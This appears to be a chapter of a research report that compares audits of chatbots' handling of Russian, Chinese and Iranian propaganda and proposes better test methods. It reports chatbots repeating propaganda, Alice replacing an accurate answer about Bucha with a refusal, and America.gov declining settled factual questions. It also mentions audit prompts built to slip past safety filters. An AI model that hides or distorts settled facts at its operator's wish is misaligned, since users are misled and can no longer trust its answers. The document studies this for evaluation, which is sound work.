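Audits of consumer chatbots with web search switched on have reported very different failure rates. In March 2025 NewsGuard published an audit of claims from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian propaganda. Its staff tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims, presenting each claim in a neutral question, a leading question and a request to write something that spread it. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in 33% of answers, debunked it in 48% and gave no real answer in 18%. NewsGuard concluded that Russia was "grooming" the models, meaning it was flooding the web with falsehoods for the models to learn or find.

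In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found that only 5% of chatbot answers (21 of 416) supported a false claim, and about two-thirds of those came from Gemini. On 22 April 2025, they had put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times each from Manchester and four from Bern. The researchers accused NewsGuard of withholding its full list of prompts, choosing obscure ones designed to evade safety filters, and counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation as if they had repeated it.

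Their own figures show that the choice of claims can't be the whole explanation. Five of their 13 prompts came from NewsGuard's report, and these produced 160 of the 416 answers. Even if all 21 bad answers had come from those five prompts, the failure rate on them would have been 13%, still far below NewsGuard's 33%. The remaining gap must come from other differences, such as the wider range of chatbots NewsGuard tested, its malicious requests and its rules for counting failures. Timing may also have helped, because NewsGuard's report was already public by 22 April and a chatbot with web search could have retrieved its finding that the claims were false.

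The 5% figure is less precise than the 416 answers make it seem. Each prompt accounts for 32 answers, or 7.7% of the total, so one more claim that fooled every chatbot would more than double the reported rate.

Chatbots cited the Pravda network in 34 of the 416 answers (8%), but never in response to the three prompts about widely debunked claims. All 34 answers came from NewsGuard's prompts or from prompts that matched very specific Pravda stories, for example about biological laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little, so that a chatbot uses whatever it finds. They consider this evidence against grooming, which they would have expected to affect all types of prompt. However, they acknowledge that someone can create a void artificially, and a propagandist could do so by inventing events that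 no serious newspaper covers. Their evidence therefore counts against the idea that Russia has corrupted the models' answers in general, but much less against targeted manipulation.

Models repeated claims most often in a test made entirely of data voids, in this case topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the British non-profit Global Disinformation Index, tested two models on such topics. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of its 128 answers about false or contested claims, and Mistral Large did so in 71% of its 128.

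The answers classed as "repeated" differ widely, though. When asked whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude relayed a Russian defence ministry statement that it had, but added that all the reports it could find came from Russian state media and that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral answered "Yes" in one reply, without a caveat. When GDI asked Mistral the same question eight times, the replies ranged from treating the capture as settled fact to saying there was no evidence for it.

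Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented 28% as true and Mistral 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all 128 answers. The two models have the same failure rate if repeating a claim counts as failure, but Mistral's is clearly higher if only endorsing it does. Counting only endorsement makes more sense for a labeller, because a claim made only by one side's army, with no independent evidence for or against it, should be labelled "unresolved". Claude's answer about Volnoye came close to treating the claim that way.

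In July 2026, the American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false claims from China and Iran as well as Russia. NPR published the results in August as *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. Each chatbot was asked a neutral question and a leading one about every claim. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed the monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all six chatbots rejected its premise. On average, the chatbots debunked the false claim about three-quarters of the time.

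NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it opened with a correct verdict or challenge to the premise, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. It called answers that did only some of these "muddled" and counted them as failures. Meta AI, for example, treated a fake video bearing the logo of the magazine Le Point as a genuine report that Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Google objected that many "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that such questions are rare in normal use. The second point is probably fair, and it applies to every audit of this kind, because the failure rate on claims that researchers chose for their difficulty is not the rate an ordinary user would meet.

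NPR's standard counts non-answers as failures, along with repeated falsehoods, so NewsGuard's 2025 audit would have a failure rate of roughly 52% by that standard. The drop to about 25% in NPR's audit may reflect better models, but the two audits also used different claims and chatbots, and NPR made no malicious requests.

Some researchers count the sources that models cite instead of the models' verdicts on claims. In 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London-based research group, put 300 questions about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages. About 18% of the answers cited a source that ISD attributed to the Russian state. The share rose from just over a tenth for neutral questions to about a quarter for malicious ones. A Berlin group called Dosimeter asked ten assistants about ten Russian falsehoods, and 12.5% of 1,000 answers used Kremlin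 propaganda channels as sources, according to *Kas tehisaru toob Vene propaganda koolitundi?* (2026) in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht.

| Audit | Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | False Pravda claims, some in malicious wordings | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Kremlin claims, some obscure | Supporting the claim | 5% |
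| GDI | Claims in data voids | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 70% and 71% |
| GDI | Claims in data voids | Presenting the claim as true | 20% and 34% |
| NPR | Recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims | Anything short of a full debunk | About 25% |
| ISD | The war in Ukraine | Citing a Russian state-attributed source | About 18% |
| Dosimeter | Ten Russian falsehoods | Using a Kremlin channel as a source | 12.5% |

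Whether an answer cites a source is a poor measure of whether it accepts the source's claims. Alyukov and colleagues found Pravda links in 34 answers, only four of which used them to support a false claim. When GDI blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches, the number of answers drawing on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one, but the number agreeing with the false claim did not clearly change. An honest account of the Przewodów explosion written that night would have cited the Russian defence ministry, because its denial was part of the evidence.

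Researchers also differ over which outlets count as Russian, and the definition affects how often AI models are found to cite them. In November 2026 NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence published a study of 18,263 AI answers about Latvia's parliamentary elections. Among answers to questions in Russian, 34.6% cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced, but 17.8% cited one that such a state owned directly, according to Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026). The shares were much lower in English and Latvian.

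Older audits also have the problem of a partisan answer key. In October 2023 Makhortykh and colleagues gave Perplexity, Google Bard and Bing Chat 28 prompts, four times each. Depending on the chatbot, 27% to 44% of the answers differed at least partly from a baseline that three experts had set. For a prompt about how many Russian soldiers had died, the researchers took a baseline of 120,000 to 240,000 from Western media reports and the claims of Ukrainian authorities. The chatbots' figures ranged from 34,000 to 300,000. The researchers' paper, *Stochastic lies*, acknowledges that the answers may have diverged because there is no agreement on the true number. But a Ukrainian official's estimate of Russian deaths is an opponent's claim, so a test should include it as an item to be checked against independent evidence.

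Old falsehoods are also easier for models, which can learn from published fact-checks or look them up. In 2023, all three chatbots already rejected the claims that Nazis ruled Ukraine and that Ukraine had staged the Bucha massacre. The Estonian benchmark's narratives are mostly of this familiar kind, so Claude Fable 5's score of 95.2 is weak evidence of how it would judge a new claim from the front. Repeating an audit does not solve this problem, because companies can react to the first one. After NPR shared failed queries with Microsoft, the company's search engine stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had already updated some of its responses.

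NewsGuard, Alyukov and colleagues, and NPR all built their questions from falsehoods, so their audits, like the Estonian benchmark, don't test how models judge true claims. With little extra work, an evaluator could add true claims from the same governments and publish all the answers in full. Other researchers could then recount the answers using their own definition of failure.

### Contested history from 45 countries

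*HistoricalMisinfo*, a dataset released in February 2026, covers a wider range of material, with 500 contested events from 45 countries. It pairs a factual account of each event with a documented revisionist one, which denies or distorts what happened. Researchers can ask a model about an event neutrally or request the revisionist version outright, then compare its answer with both accounts. The models they tested gave answers much closer to the revisionist account when asked for it.

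A model can't do well on this dataset just by distrusting Russia, since the dataset also covers histories distorted by many other governments and movements. A model that is lenient towards its developer's home country could also score worse, provided the dataset includes that country's episodes. But a model that distrusted every official history could still do well, because each event's revisionist account is by definition the wrong one. To detect this, the dataset would need cases in which a government's disputed account turned out to be right, as Russia's did at Przewodów.

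It is also too small to measure bias against any one country. It has 500 events across 45 countries, or about 11 each, and an error rate based on 11 events can have a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way. Comparing groups of countries, such as a model's home country and its allies against their rivals, would give more precise error rates. The results would still concern historical events, on which scholars have had years to publish and models have had plenty of text to train on.

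## Models run by a government or under its law: Russia, Ukraine and the United States

In wartime, a labeller may have to judge the claims of the government that runs it, or of a government that its operator must obey. Yandex, one of Russia's leading technology companies, must obey the Russian government. A consortium of Russian investors bought its Russian business in 2024, and state censorship heavily influences its search engines, as Nilsson-Julien reported in *Russia's war in Ukraine* (2026). Yandex also makes Alice, an AI assistant that runs in its browser, search results and smart speakers.

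### Alice in three languages

In January 2026, Policy Genome, a project that Ihor Samokhodskyi founded, published an audit of Alice, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. Samokhodskyi asked each model seven questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian, including whether Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre and who shot down flight MH17. Two evaluators scored the 126 answers, according to Res Publica's *Yandex*, a Lithuanian repost of an article from the EU's EUvsDisinfo site.

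In Russian, Alice answered all seven questions and gave the Kremlin's line in six. In English, it refused six of the seven. In Ukrainian, it mostly either refused or gave pro-Kremlin answers. DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian but used Kremlin terms in two of its seven Russian answers, for example calling the 2022 invasion a "special military operation" (Samokhodskyi, *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, 2026).

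Seven questions per language is a tiny sample, but it is enough to show that Alice behaves differently in Russian and English. Even if the one English answer that was not a refusal had also followed the Kremlin's line, a split at least that lopsided would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The evidence on DeepSeek is much weaker. If two of its 21 answers contained Kremlin terms regardless of language, both would be in Russian one time in ten. All seven questions also concern Kremlin narratives, so the audit is as one-sided as Estonia's benchmark.

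The four Western chatbots never endorsed propaganda, and 86–95% of their answers were accurate. Samokhodskyi also says that 5–19% of their answers showed false balance. Some answers must have been counted as both accurate and falsely balanced. Each chatbot gave 21 answers, so one with four falsely balanced answers (19%) had at most 17 others (81%), but every chatbot had at least 18 accurate answers (86%).

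The European Union, which supports Ukraine in the war, funded the work through a fellowship programme. Policy Genome also invited institutions to request custom audits in *Auditing AI in Conflict*, its announcement of an event presenting the results, so striking findings could benefit the project. However, Samokhodskyi published the data and method, so other researchers can rescore the answers.

In a screen recording, Samokhodskyi asked Alice in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged. Alice first wrote that there was no convincing evidence that Ukraine had organised the killings, then replaced this with a stock reply that it might be wrong on some topics and had better keep quiet about them. Samokhodskyi's accounts differ on whether users could read the first answer. The 2026 article says that Alice replaced it before showing it to users, but *I tested Russia's AI* says that it stayed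 on the screen for seconds.

The score depends on when the tester copies the text, because a correct answer appears first and is then replaced by a refusal. Users can act only on what remains, so the evaluator should score the response as a refusal and keep the deleted answer as separate evidence.

Samokhodskyi concludes that Alice "knows the truth" and that its makers programmed it to hide that truth. The audit's methodology page, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, sets a more modest aim, "not to prove intent or infer causality", which fits the recording better. One part of Alice produced an accurate answer and another part removed it. The second part may react to true statements about Bucha, or it may block any answer on the topic in English, true or false. A tester could check by asking English questions whose accurate answers suit Moscow, such as whose missile landed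 in Przewodów, and comparing how often Alice deletes its first answer to those and to questions about Bucha.

Alice's evasiveness has also annoyed Russian officials. In May 2024 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, called it a "terrible coward" for dodging questions about American laws on seizing Russian assets and the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera, according to The Moscow Times (2024). By January 2026 Alice was answering all seven of Samokhodskyi's questions in Russian. Political pressure may explain the change, though Medvedev's questions were different.

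### Russian plans and working systems

Russian institutions also evaluate models. According to Res Publica, an institute at the Presidential Academy ranked them by how well their answers matched "national values and ideological principles", and Alice came first. The institute could therefore give full marks to an answer about Bucha that would get none from Policy Genome.

Russia's parliament passed a law in July 2026 that could require some models to take a test of this kind. It came into force on 1 September, with some provisions deferred until March 2027. To qualify as "sovereign", a model must have a majority-Russian owner and go through a procedure confirming that it respects "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", according to Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence*. The government may reserve sensitive uses, such as state information systems and banking, for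 sovereign models.

Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, says that Russia's digital ministry is writing the criteria with the FSB, the domestic security service. Dev.ua's *Russia wants to create a "sovereign" AI with "correct" values* relays the claim that testers will also use trick questions to see whether a model departs from the approved line. Both accounts come from Ukrainian organisations describing an enemy's policy, and the second describes benchmarks still in preparation. They are evidence of what Russia plans to test, but no model's results are available yet.

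GigaChat, the assistant of the Russian bank Sberbank, is better known for evasion than for propaganda. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that researchers at Ghent University compared 14 leading models and found the most political censorship in GigaChat and YandexGPT, Yandex's language model. Asmolov cites tests by the news site Meduza in which Russian models often refused sensitive questions on grounds of temporary restrictions or neutrality, while Chinese models tended to repeat the official line. These tests show when GigaChat refuses to answer, but they reveal little about how it judges a claim when it does answer. According to the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, Alexander Vedyakhin of Sberbank has offered "friendly" states sovereign models of their own, which would at first be slower and in some areas less clever than foreign ones but "will correspond to traditional values". This sales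 offer does not show that any such model works as described.

State-backed fact-checking also mixes working projects with announcements. War on Fakes publishes verdicts that support the official account. Another state-backed site, Lapsha.Media, invites users to share analyses of alleged fakes, though Asmolov notes that outsiders can hardly tell how many people take part in such schemes. Andrey Kondrashov, the head of the state news agency TASS, told a media forum in Beijing that the Global Fact-Checking Network, which the Russian state sponsors, uses AI to identify false information and its primary sources. Asmolov treats this as a statement of intent and warns that it is not independent evidence of a fully working system. To test Kondrashov's claim, an evaluator would need the network's verdicts on claims that embarrass the Russian government and a record of what the AI contributed to each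 verdict.

A fact-checker loyal to a government can also mislead with an accurate finding. In a case that Asmolov cites, fact-checkers associated with the Iranian regime pointed out that someone had used AI to modify images of protests, then presented this as proof that the protests themselves were staged. Scoring the picture and the event as separate claims, as with the images from Minab, lets an evaluator accept the finding about the images without accepting the conclusion about the protests, which doesn't follow from it.

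### Four versions of the same model

In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested the assumption that a model adapted for Ukrainians will reject Russian narratives and one adapted for Russians will accept them. They used four models that anyone can download. One was Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google. The other three were versions of Gemma that developers had trained further, two for Ukrainian use (Lapa and MamayLM) and one for Russian use (Saiga). Since all four share a starting point, differences between their answers should come from the extra training.

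The researchers wrote ten prompts, each setting a Kremlin account against the one that the historical and legal record supports. One asked whether the Euromaidan uprising of 2013–14 was a popular protest or a coup organised by the United States. For each prompt, the model had to divide 100% between the two accounts. Each prompt came in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and in two formats. The "expert" format told the model to act as a neutral historian, rank the arguments for each account and avoid balancing them artificially. The conversational format asked for about three sentences on each account. This produced 240 scores, 60 for each model.

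| Model | Adapted for | Average share given to the factual account (Russian, expert format) |
|---|---|---|
| Saiga | Russian use | 78% |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian use | 77.5% |
| Gemma 3 | No particular country | 70% |
| Lapa | Ukrainian use | 50.5% |

Lapa gave the Kremlin account the larger share on six of the ten prompts. The gap between Saiga and Lapa was 15 points in English, 19 in Ukrainian and 27.5 in Russian. The models differed most on the claim that Ukraine has a Nazi regime, where Saiga gave the factual account 95% and Lapa 30%. Both had listed much the same facts, including the poor election results of Ukraine's far-right parties. Saiga called the opposing arguments propaganda before giving its figure, while Lapa treated them as legitimate historical counterarguments.

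Kamińska and Klynina call the result a "Fine-Tuning Paradox", but it rests largely on one model, Lapa. The other Ukrainian-oriented model, MamayLM, which a Bulgarian institute built for Ukraine, finished 27 points ahead of Lapa and only half a point behind Saiga. The study therefore refutes the rule that a Ukrainian-oriented model will resist Russian narratives best, but it doesn't show that such models generally resist them worse. Each average is also based on only ten prompts. The researchers ran each prompt five times, but with settings that make a model pick its most likely next word every time, so the repeats produced identical scores and added no information.

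The results also depended on the format of the question. In Russian, MamayLM was 8.5 points above the four-model average on the expert prompts and slightly below it on the conversational ones. When asked in the expert format whether Ukrainians and Russians are distinct nations, Gemma wrote that the evidence for a distinct Ukrainian nation was significantly stronger, but gave that account 35%. In the conversational format it gave the same account 75%. An evaluator who collects only percentages would misread the first answer, so it helps to check a sample of the percentages against the accompanying text.

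The study offers several explanations for Lapa's scores but tests none of them. Lapa's extra training may have used mostly literary and everyday Ukrainian, while Saiga's may have included Russian-language journalism that rebuts these narratives. When asked a question in Russian, Lapa may also fall back on what Gemma originally learned. This last explanation fits the figures poorly, because it should have moved Lapa towards Gemma's 70%. Researchers could test these explanations by training fresh copies of Gemma on known collections of text and comparing the results.

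Some answers hardly varied. All four models gave the factual account of Crimea's annexation exactly 75% in the Russian expert format, and Lapa never went below 60% on the Bucha massacre. Kamińska and Klynina attribute this to the extensive legal and forensic documentation of both events. If they are right, a benchmark made of famous, well-documented cases will understate how much models differ on obscure ones.

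Saiga is Russian in the sense that developers adapted it for the Russian language and Russian readers. Alice is Russian in that sense too, but it is also run by a Russian company, Yandex, which obeys Russian law. Kamińska and Klynina ran Saiga with no added instructions or filters, and in Russian it mostly favoured the factual accounts. Alice, under Yandex's control, mostly gave the Kremlin's accounts. The two studies used different questions and scoring, and two models are too few to establish a rule, but the results suggest that an evaluator will learn more from knowing who can change a labeller than from knowing its nationality.

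### America.gov's first two days

In the United States, the America.gov chatbot's answers changed within hours of its launch on 29 September 2026. The site helps people find federal services. The White House's National Design Studio built it, and the General Services Administration, a federal agency, runs it. According to *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026), it uses Gemini and Grok to answer questions using information from about 29,000 government websites.

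The Associated Press asked the America.gov chatbot about subjects on which President Trump has made false or disputed claims. It answered that official sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the outcome of the 2020 election, that the Constitution allows nobody to win the presidency more than twice, and that recent warming is largely due to human emissions. While Trump was still speaking at the launch event, the chatbot began declining "political questions", including whether Congress had impeached him and whether a jury had convicted him of felonies (Weissert et al., *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, 2026).

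The refusals were not permanent or universal. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) gives enough detail to reconstruct part of the sequence.

| When | Who asked about the 2020 election | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September, at launch | Associated Press | No fraud that changed the outcome |
| 29 September, during Trump's speech | Associated Press | Refused |
| 30 September, about 9.15 am | Lotz | Refused |
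| 30 September | Lotz's colleague in Arkansas | Biden won |
| 30 September, afternoon | Lotz | Biden won |

The White House did not explain the changes. An unnamed official told CNN's Daniel Dale that the site would "continue to be updated" to provide the most accurate federal information. The official added that "the President and Administration have been clear about issues surrounding the 2020 election", according to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026). A later statement again promised updates and accuracy.

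In its headline on the Associated Press report, Fortune said that the White House had made the chatbot stop answering. The news agency AFP was more cautious, reporting in The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) that it was unclear whether the administration had changed any settings. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz some innocent explanations. The questions may be close to the model's threshold for being too political, so it answers or refuses them partly at random. Gemini and Grok may also treat them differently, and the site may reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an organisation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could be responsible but said that the guardrails might also be steering answers towards what the president or his party wants.

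Lotz's three refusals that morning, about the election, the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 and Barack Obama's birthplace, don't show whether the chatbot was refusing at random or its instructions had changed. If it refused each question half the time at random, it would refuse all three one time in eight. Asking each question 50 times an hour, in fresh wording to avoid stored answers, would have been more informative. A change of instructions would make the refusal rate jump on many questions at once, whereas random refusals would continue at a steady rate.

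Most of the questions in these reports also had accurate answers that contradict or embarrass Trump, such as those about the 2020 election, his impeachments and Obama's birthplace. Refusing to answer them helps the operator, but a chatbot that refused every question about elections and impeachments would have behaved in the same way. A reporter could have checked whether the refusals were specific to Trump by also asking whether Congress had impeached Bill Clinton. On 30 September the chatbot still rejected the claim that inflation under Joe Biden was the worst ever, which is some evidence against a rule that protected Trump on every subject.

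An executive order that Trump signed in July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Under the order, a truth-seeking model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The blog post *America.gov Knew Biden Won. Then It Stopped Answering* (robcruise, 2026) contrasts the refusals with the administration's demand for truthful AI.

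An agency that counted only wrong answers would miss refusals, because a refusal contains no false statement. Who won an election is also a question about an event, so a labeller that files it under "political commentary" has declined to judge a settled fact. The order works through contracts with the companies that sell the models, and an agency can add its own instructions and filters after the purchase, which a check on Gemini or Grok as sold would miss.

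### Testing a labeller that can change

An operator can change a labeller's verdicts without changing the underlying model. For example, America.gov answers from government websites, so an agency could alter an answer about the 2020 election by rewriting the page the answer is based on.

| What the operator can change | Where it matters | What the tester should keep |
|---|---|---|
| A filter on finished answers | Alice's deleted answer about Bucha | A screen recording |
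| Instructions to the model | One possible cause of America.gov's refusals | Dated answers to the same questions |
| The sources the model reads | America.gov's 29,000 websites | Copies of the pages it cites |
| The model itself | America.gov uses both Gemini and Grok | The model's name and version, if the operator gives them |

A test result therefore describes only the version of the labeller that the evaluator tested, on the day of the test. Sberbank's partners can download GigaChat and run it themselves, but a good score for the downloaded model would not show how Sberbank's own service answers. The evaluator has to question the product that people use, from several places and accounts, and record the date, time, language and exact wording. Testing the bare model as well is useful because a difference between the two scores shows how much the operator's additions matter.

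An evaluator can detect even small changes in a labeller by repeating the test on the same claims. Suppose a labeller judges the same 100 claims in March and April. Twelve claims that had a verdict in March are "unresolved" in April, and two that were "unresolved" now have a verdict. If the 14 changes were random and equally likely in either direction, a split of 12 to two or wider would occur about once in 80 tests. If the correct verdict would embarrass the operator in 11 of the 12 newly unresolved claims, but in only half of the full set, the labeller has probably become more protective of the operator. If new evidence emerged between the two dates, the evaluator must update the reference labels before comparing the results.

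Operators can also change only the answers that a tester has complained about, as Microsoft did after NPR's audit. Each round of testing therefore needs some claims that are repeated every time, to measure change, and some that the operator has not seen. Anyone can run these tests on a public chatbot. To test a ministry's internal labeller, an auditor would need permanent access and notice of every change to the model, instructions, filters and sources. The auditor could then use unannounced tests to check whether the ministry was reporting every change.

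### Showing competing accounts instead of verdicts

Asmolov proposes that models set out how the different sides understand an event and what each side assumes, perhaps as a simulated debate between recognisable viewpoints, instead of issuing verdicts. He argues that if each country relies on its own model to decide what is true, the verdicts will become incompatible and people will no longer share a set of facts. A government can also take control of a model that issues verdicts and use it to discredit dissent. He expects a model that presents the different views to be harder for an authoritarian government to exploit, because it would not settle the question.

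One objection is that this gives inventions the same weight as settled facts. Samokhodskyi makes much the same objection to Western chatbots. When asked who provoked the conflict in Ukraine, one of them answered that it "depends on one's perspective", although courts and UN investigations have documented Russia's aggression. *Do AI models amplify conflict and deny atrocities?* (Kryshtal, 2026) tested nine configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI on 90 scenarios. When the prompt asked for "balance" in cases where courts had already assigned responsibility, five of the nine failed 80–100% of the time. Lapa's answer about the supposed Nazi regime made the same mistake by presenting propaganda as one side of a scholarly debate.

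Asmolov replies that accepting several interpretations does not make all claims equally valid. The model would separate verifiable claims, contested interpretations and underlying assumptions. It would still state as fact that Russian forces invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and it would present competing views only on questions such as how far NATO's expansion influenced the decision to invade. This would improve on both answers Samokhodskyi criticises, the Kremlin's line and the vague appeal to perspective, because "who provoked the conflict?" mixes a question about events with one about motives.

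The reply answers the charge of relativism, but whoever controls the model still has to decide which layer a claim belongs in, and that decision is a judgment about the claim. A government that runs the model could move the Bucha massacre from "verifiable" to "contested" without reclassifying Ukrainian abuses. Asmolov calls separating legitimate disagreement from falsehoods a key challenge, and describes the proposal as exploratory and largely untested.

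An evaluator could test a layered model with the same two-sided set of claims, counting "contested" as an abstention. The evaluator would then compare how often the model puts established facts in the contested layer when they embarrass the operator with how often it does so when they embarrass the operator's opponent.

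## The same question about the war in 112 languages

Samokhodskyi found that Alice gave the Kremlin's line in Russian and mostly refused to answer in English. An evaluator could tell from this that something was wrong without knowing what happened in Bucha. A claim about an event is equally true in every language, so a labeller that reaches different verdicts in two languages on the same evidence must be wrong in at least one of them. A swap test that changes the language instead of the named speaker can reveal such errors without a reference label, so it works on unresolved claims, such as the one in early March that an American missile had hit the school in Minab.

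### Changing only the language

Suppose a labeller judges 100 claims true or false, once in Russian and once in Ukrainian, and its verdicts differ on 20 of them. In each of those 20 pairs, exactly one verdict is wrong. The labeller has therefore made at least 20 errors in 200 verdicts, or 10%. In general,

- average error rate over the two languages ≥ ½ × share of claims with different verdicts

The labeller could have been right both times or wrong both times on each of the other 80 claims, so the test is consistent with an error rate anywhere from 10% to 90%.

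A chatbot can also contradict itself within one language, as Grok did about the airport video. The evaluator therefore has to ask each question several times in each language and check whether the answers differ more between languages than within them. If verdicts differ on 20% of claims between Russian and Ukrainian, but on 18% between two rounds of the same questions in Russian, the language makes little difference.

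### Twenty statements about Ukraine

*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports a September 2026 test of how far GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with twenty statements about the war in Ukraine. The statements formed ten pairs, each with a pro-Russian and a pro-Ukrainian version, for example that Western sanctions on Russia are unjustified and that they are justified. Each model scored every statement ten times in each of 112 languages, counting Mandarin's two scripts separately, for a total of 67,200 scores. The prompts did not ask the models to answer as a person of any nationality.

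Chupilkin then calculated a balance for each language:

- balance = average agreement with the pro-Russian statements − average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements

It runs from −100, for complete agreement with the Ukrainian side only, to 100, for complete agreement with the Russian side only.

| Language | Balance, average of three models |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.49 |
| Swedish | −53.87 |
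| Russian | −44.97 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.72 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.31 |

The models leaned towards Ukraine in all 112 languages, but by very different amounts. The gap between Ukrainian and Russian is 25.5 points. When Chupilkin assigned languages to 197 countries and territories by official use, the average balance was −47.92. Russian is only 3 points from that average and Ukrainian almost 23, so most of the gap comes from the Ukrainian answers. Answers in Mandarin were slightly less favourable to Ukraine than answers in Russian.

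Chupilkin compared the country scores with three outside measures. A negative correlation means that one figure tends to fall as the other rises.

| Compared with | Countries | Correlation with balance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the public with a favourable view of Russia, 2024 | 35 | 0.569 |
| Failure to support Ukraine in six UN votes, 2022–23 | 183 | 0.384 |
| Aid to Ukraine relative to the donor's GDP | 41 | −0.707 |

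Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. That share is about a third for public opinion, 15% for UN votes and half for aid.

The pattern held up under several checks. Leaving out any one pair of statements hardly changed the order of the countries. The three models ranked the countries similarly, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.76. Excluding countries that use English, French or Spanish did not change the direction of any result. Counting countries with identical official languages as one made all three correlations slightly stronger.

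The margins of error are too narrow, however, because the calculation varies only the statements and the models' answers and keeps the countries fixed. Chupilkin gives a range of 0.44 to 0.62 for the correlation with public opinion. Treating the 35 countries as a sample widens it to roughly 0.29 to 0.76, which is still well above zero.

These scores do not measure accuracy. Most of the twenty statements concern motive or justification, such as whether Russia invaded mainly out of concern for its security, or whether a fair peace would give it Crimea. None is about what happened in a particular attack, who carried it out or how many people died. Chupilkin notes that "pro-Russian" and "pro-Ukrainian" describe the direction of a statement, not whether it is true. A balance of −70 is therefore no more or less accurate than one of −45, and zero is not the correct score. Some paired statements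 could also both be true, since NATO's expansion and Russia's foreign policy could each bear "substantial responsibility" for the war.

A labeller should abstain on many of these statements. The study shows that three widely used models take a position when asked for a score, and that the strength of the position depends on the user's language. It does not establish whether their verdicts on missile strikes would vary in the same way.

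### Death tolls in the attacker's language

A question about a death toll does have a right answer. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) randomly chose 50 Israeli air strikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish air strikes on Kurds from an Uppsala Conflict Data Program database. For each strike, they gave GPT-3.5 the attacker, date and place and asked how many people had died. They asked 50 times in each language, using Hebrew and Arabic for the Israeli strikes and Turkish and Kurdish for the Turkish ones.

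The estimates were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic (±11 points) and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish (±12 points). GPT-3.5 was also more likely to deny a strike or describe a different event when asked in the attacker's language. It did so in 50 responses in Hebrew and 52 in Turkish, against seven in Arabic and none in Kurdish. When asked in Turkish about Turkish strikes, GPT-3.5 often answered that 13 Turkish soldiers had died in a cave, apparently a garbled account of 13 Turkish captives killed in 2021 by the PKK, a Kurdish armed group. Counting the denials and wrong events as zero deaths would widen the average gap to more than 50%.

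GPT-3.5 overstated deaths in Hebrew as well as in Arabic. Steinert and Kazenwadel also searched Arabic news reports from the days after each Israeli strike, and the tolls in them matched the database and were lower than GPT-3.5's figures in both languages. When the model gave a number, its Hebrew estimates were lower than its Arabic ones and, on average, closer to the truth. The researchers think it failed to match strikes to their death tolls and instead gave figures from deadlier, better-known attacks, or running totals for a whole war.

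A swap test alone would have shown only a gap of a third between the two languages. An evaluator who assumed that the victims' language gave the accurate figure would have picked the less accurate one.

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. The two researchers first published their results in an August 2023 preprint, *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT* (Kazenwadel and Steinert, 2023), which put the gap at 27%. They later asked GPT-4, which is now old too, about ten strikes from each conflict and found a difference in the same direction. The 34% figure is not a reliable estimate of a current model's error, particularly if the model can look up the strike on the web.

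### One document, two analyses

The wording of GPT-3.5's answers also changed with the language of the question. When asked what had happened in an Israeli strike, GPT-3.5 mentioned children being killed six times as often in Arabic as in Hebrew, and used "terrorist" more than six times as often in Hebrew as in Arabic.

Smirnov (2026), in *The Language You Ask In*, found a similar contrast in a newer model. In January 2026, Smirnov gave ChatGPT 5.2 a link to a 2019 English-language statement in which Ukrainian civil society groups set "red lines" for the newly elected President Zelensky, and asked it to translate the statement, explain its political meaning and describe its signatories. In Russian, ChatGPT called the signatories a "quasi-elite" engaged in "ideological supervision". In Ukrainian, it called them a "professionalized, pro-Western civic elite" that restrained those in power from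 below. The two analyses gave the same facts, including the date, the kinds of organisations that signed and Zelensky's 73% of the vote.

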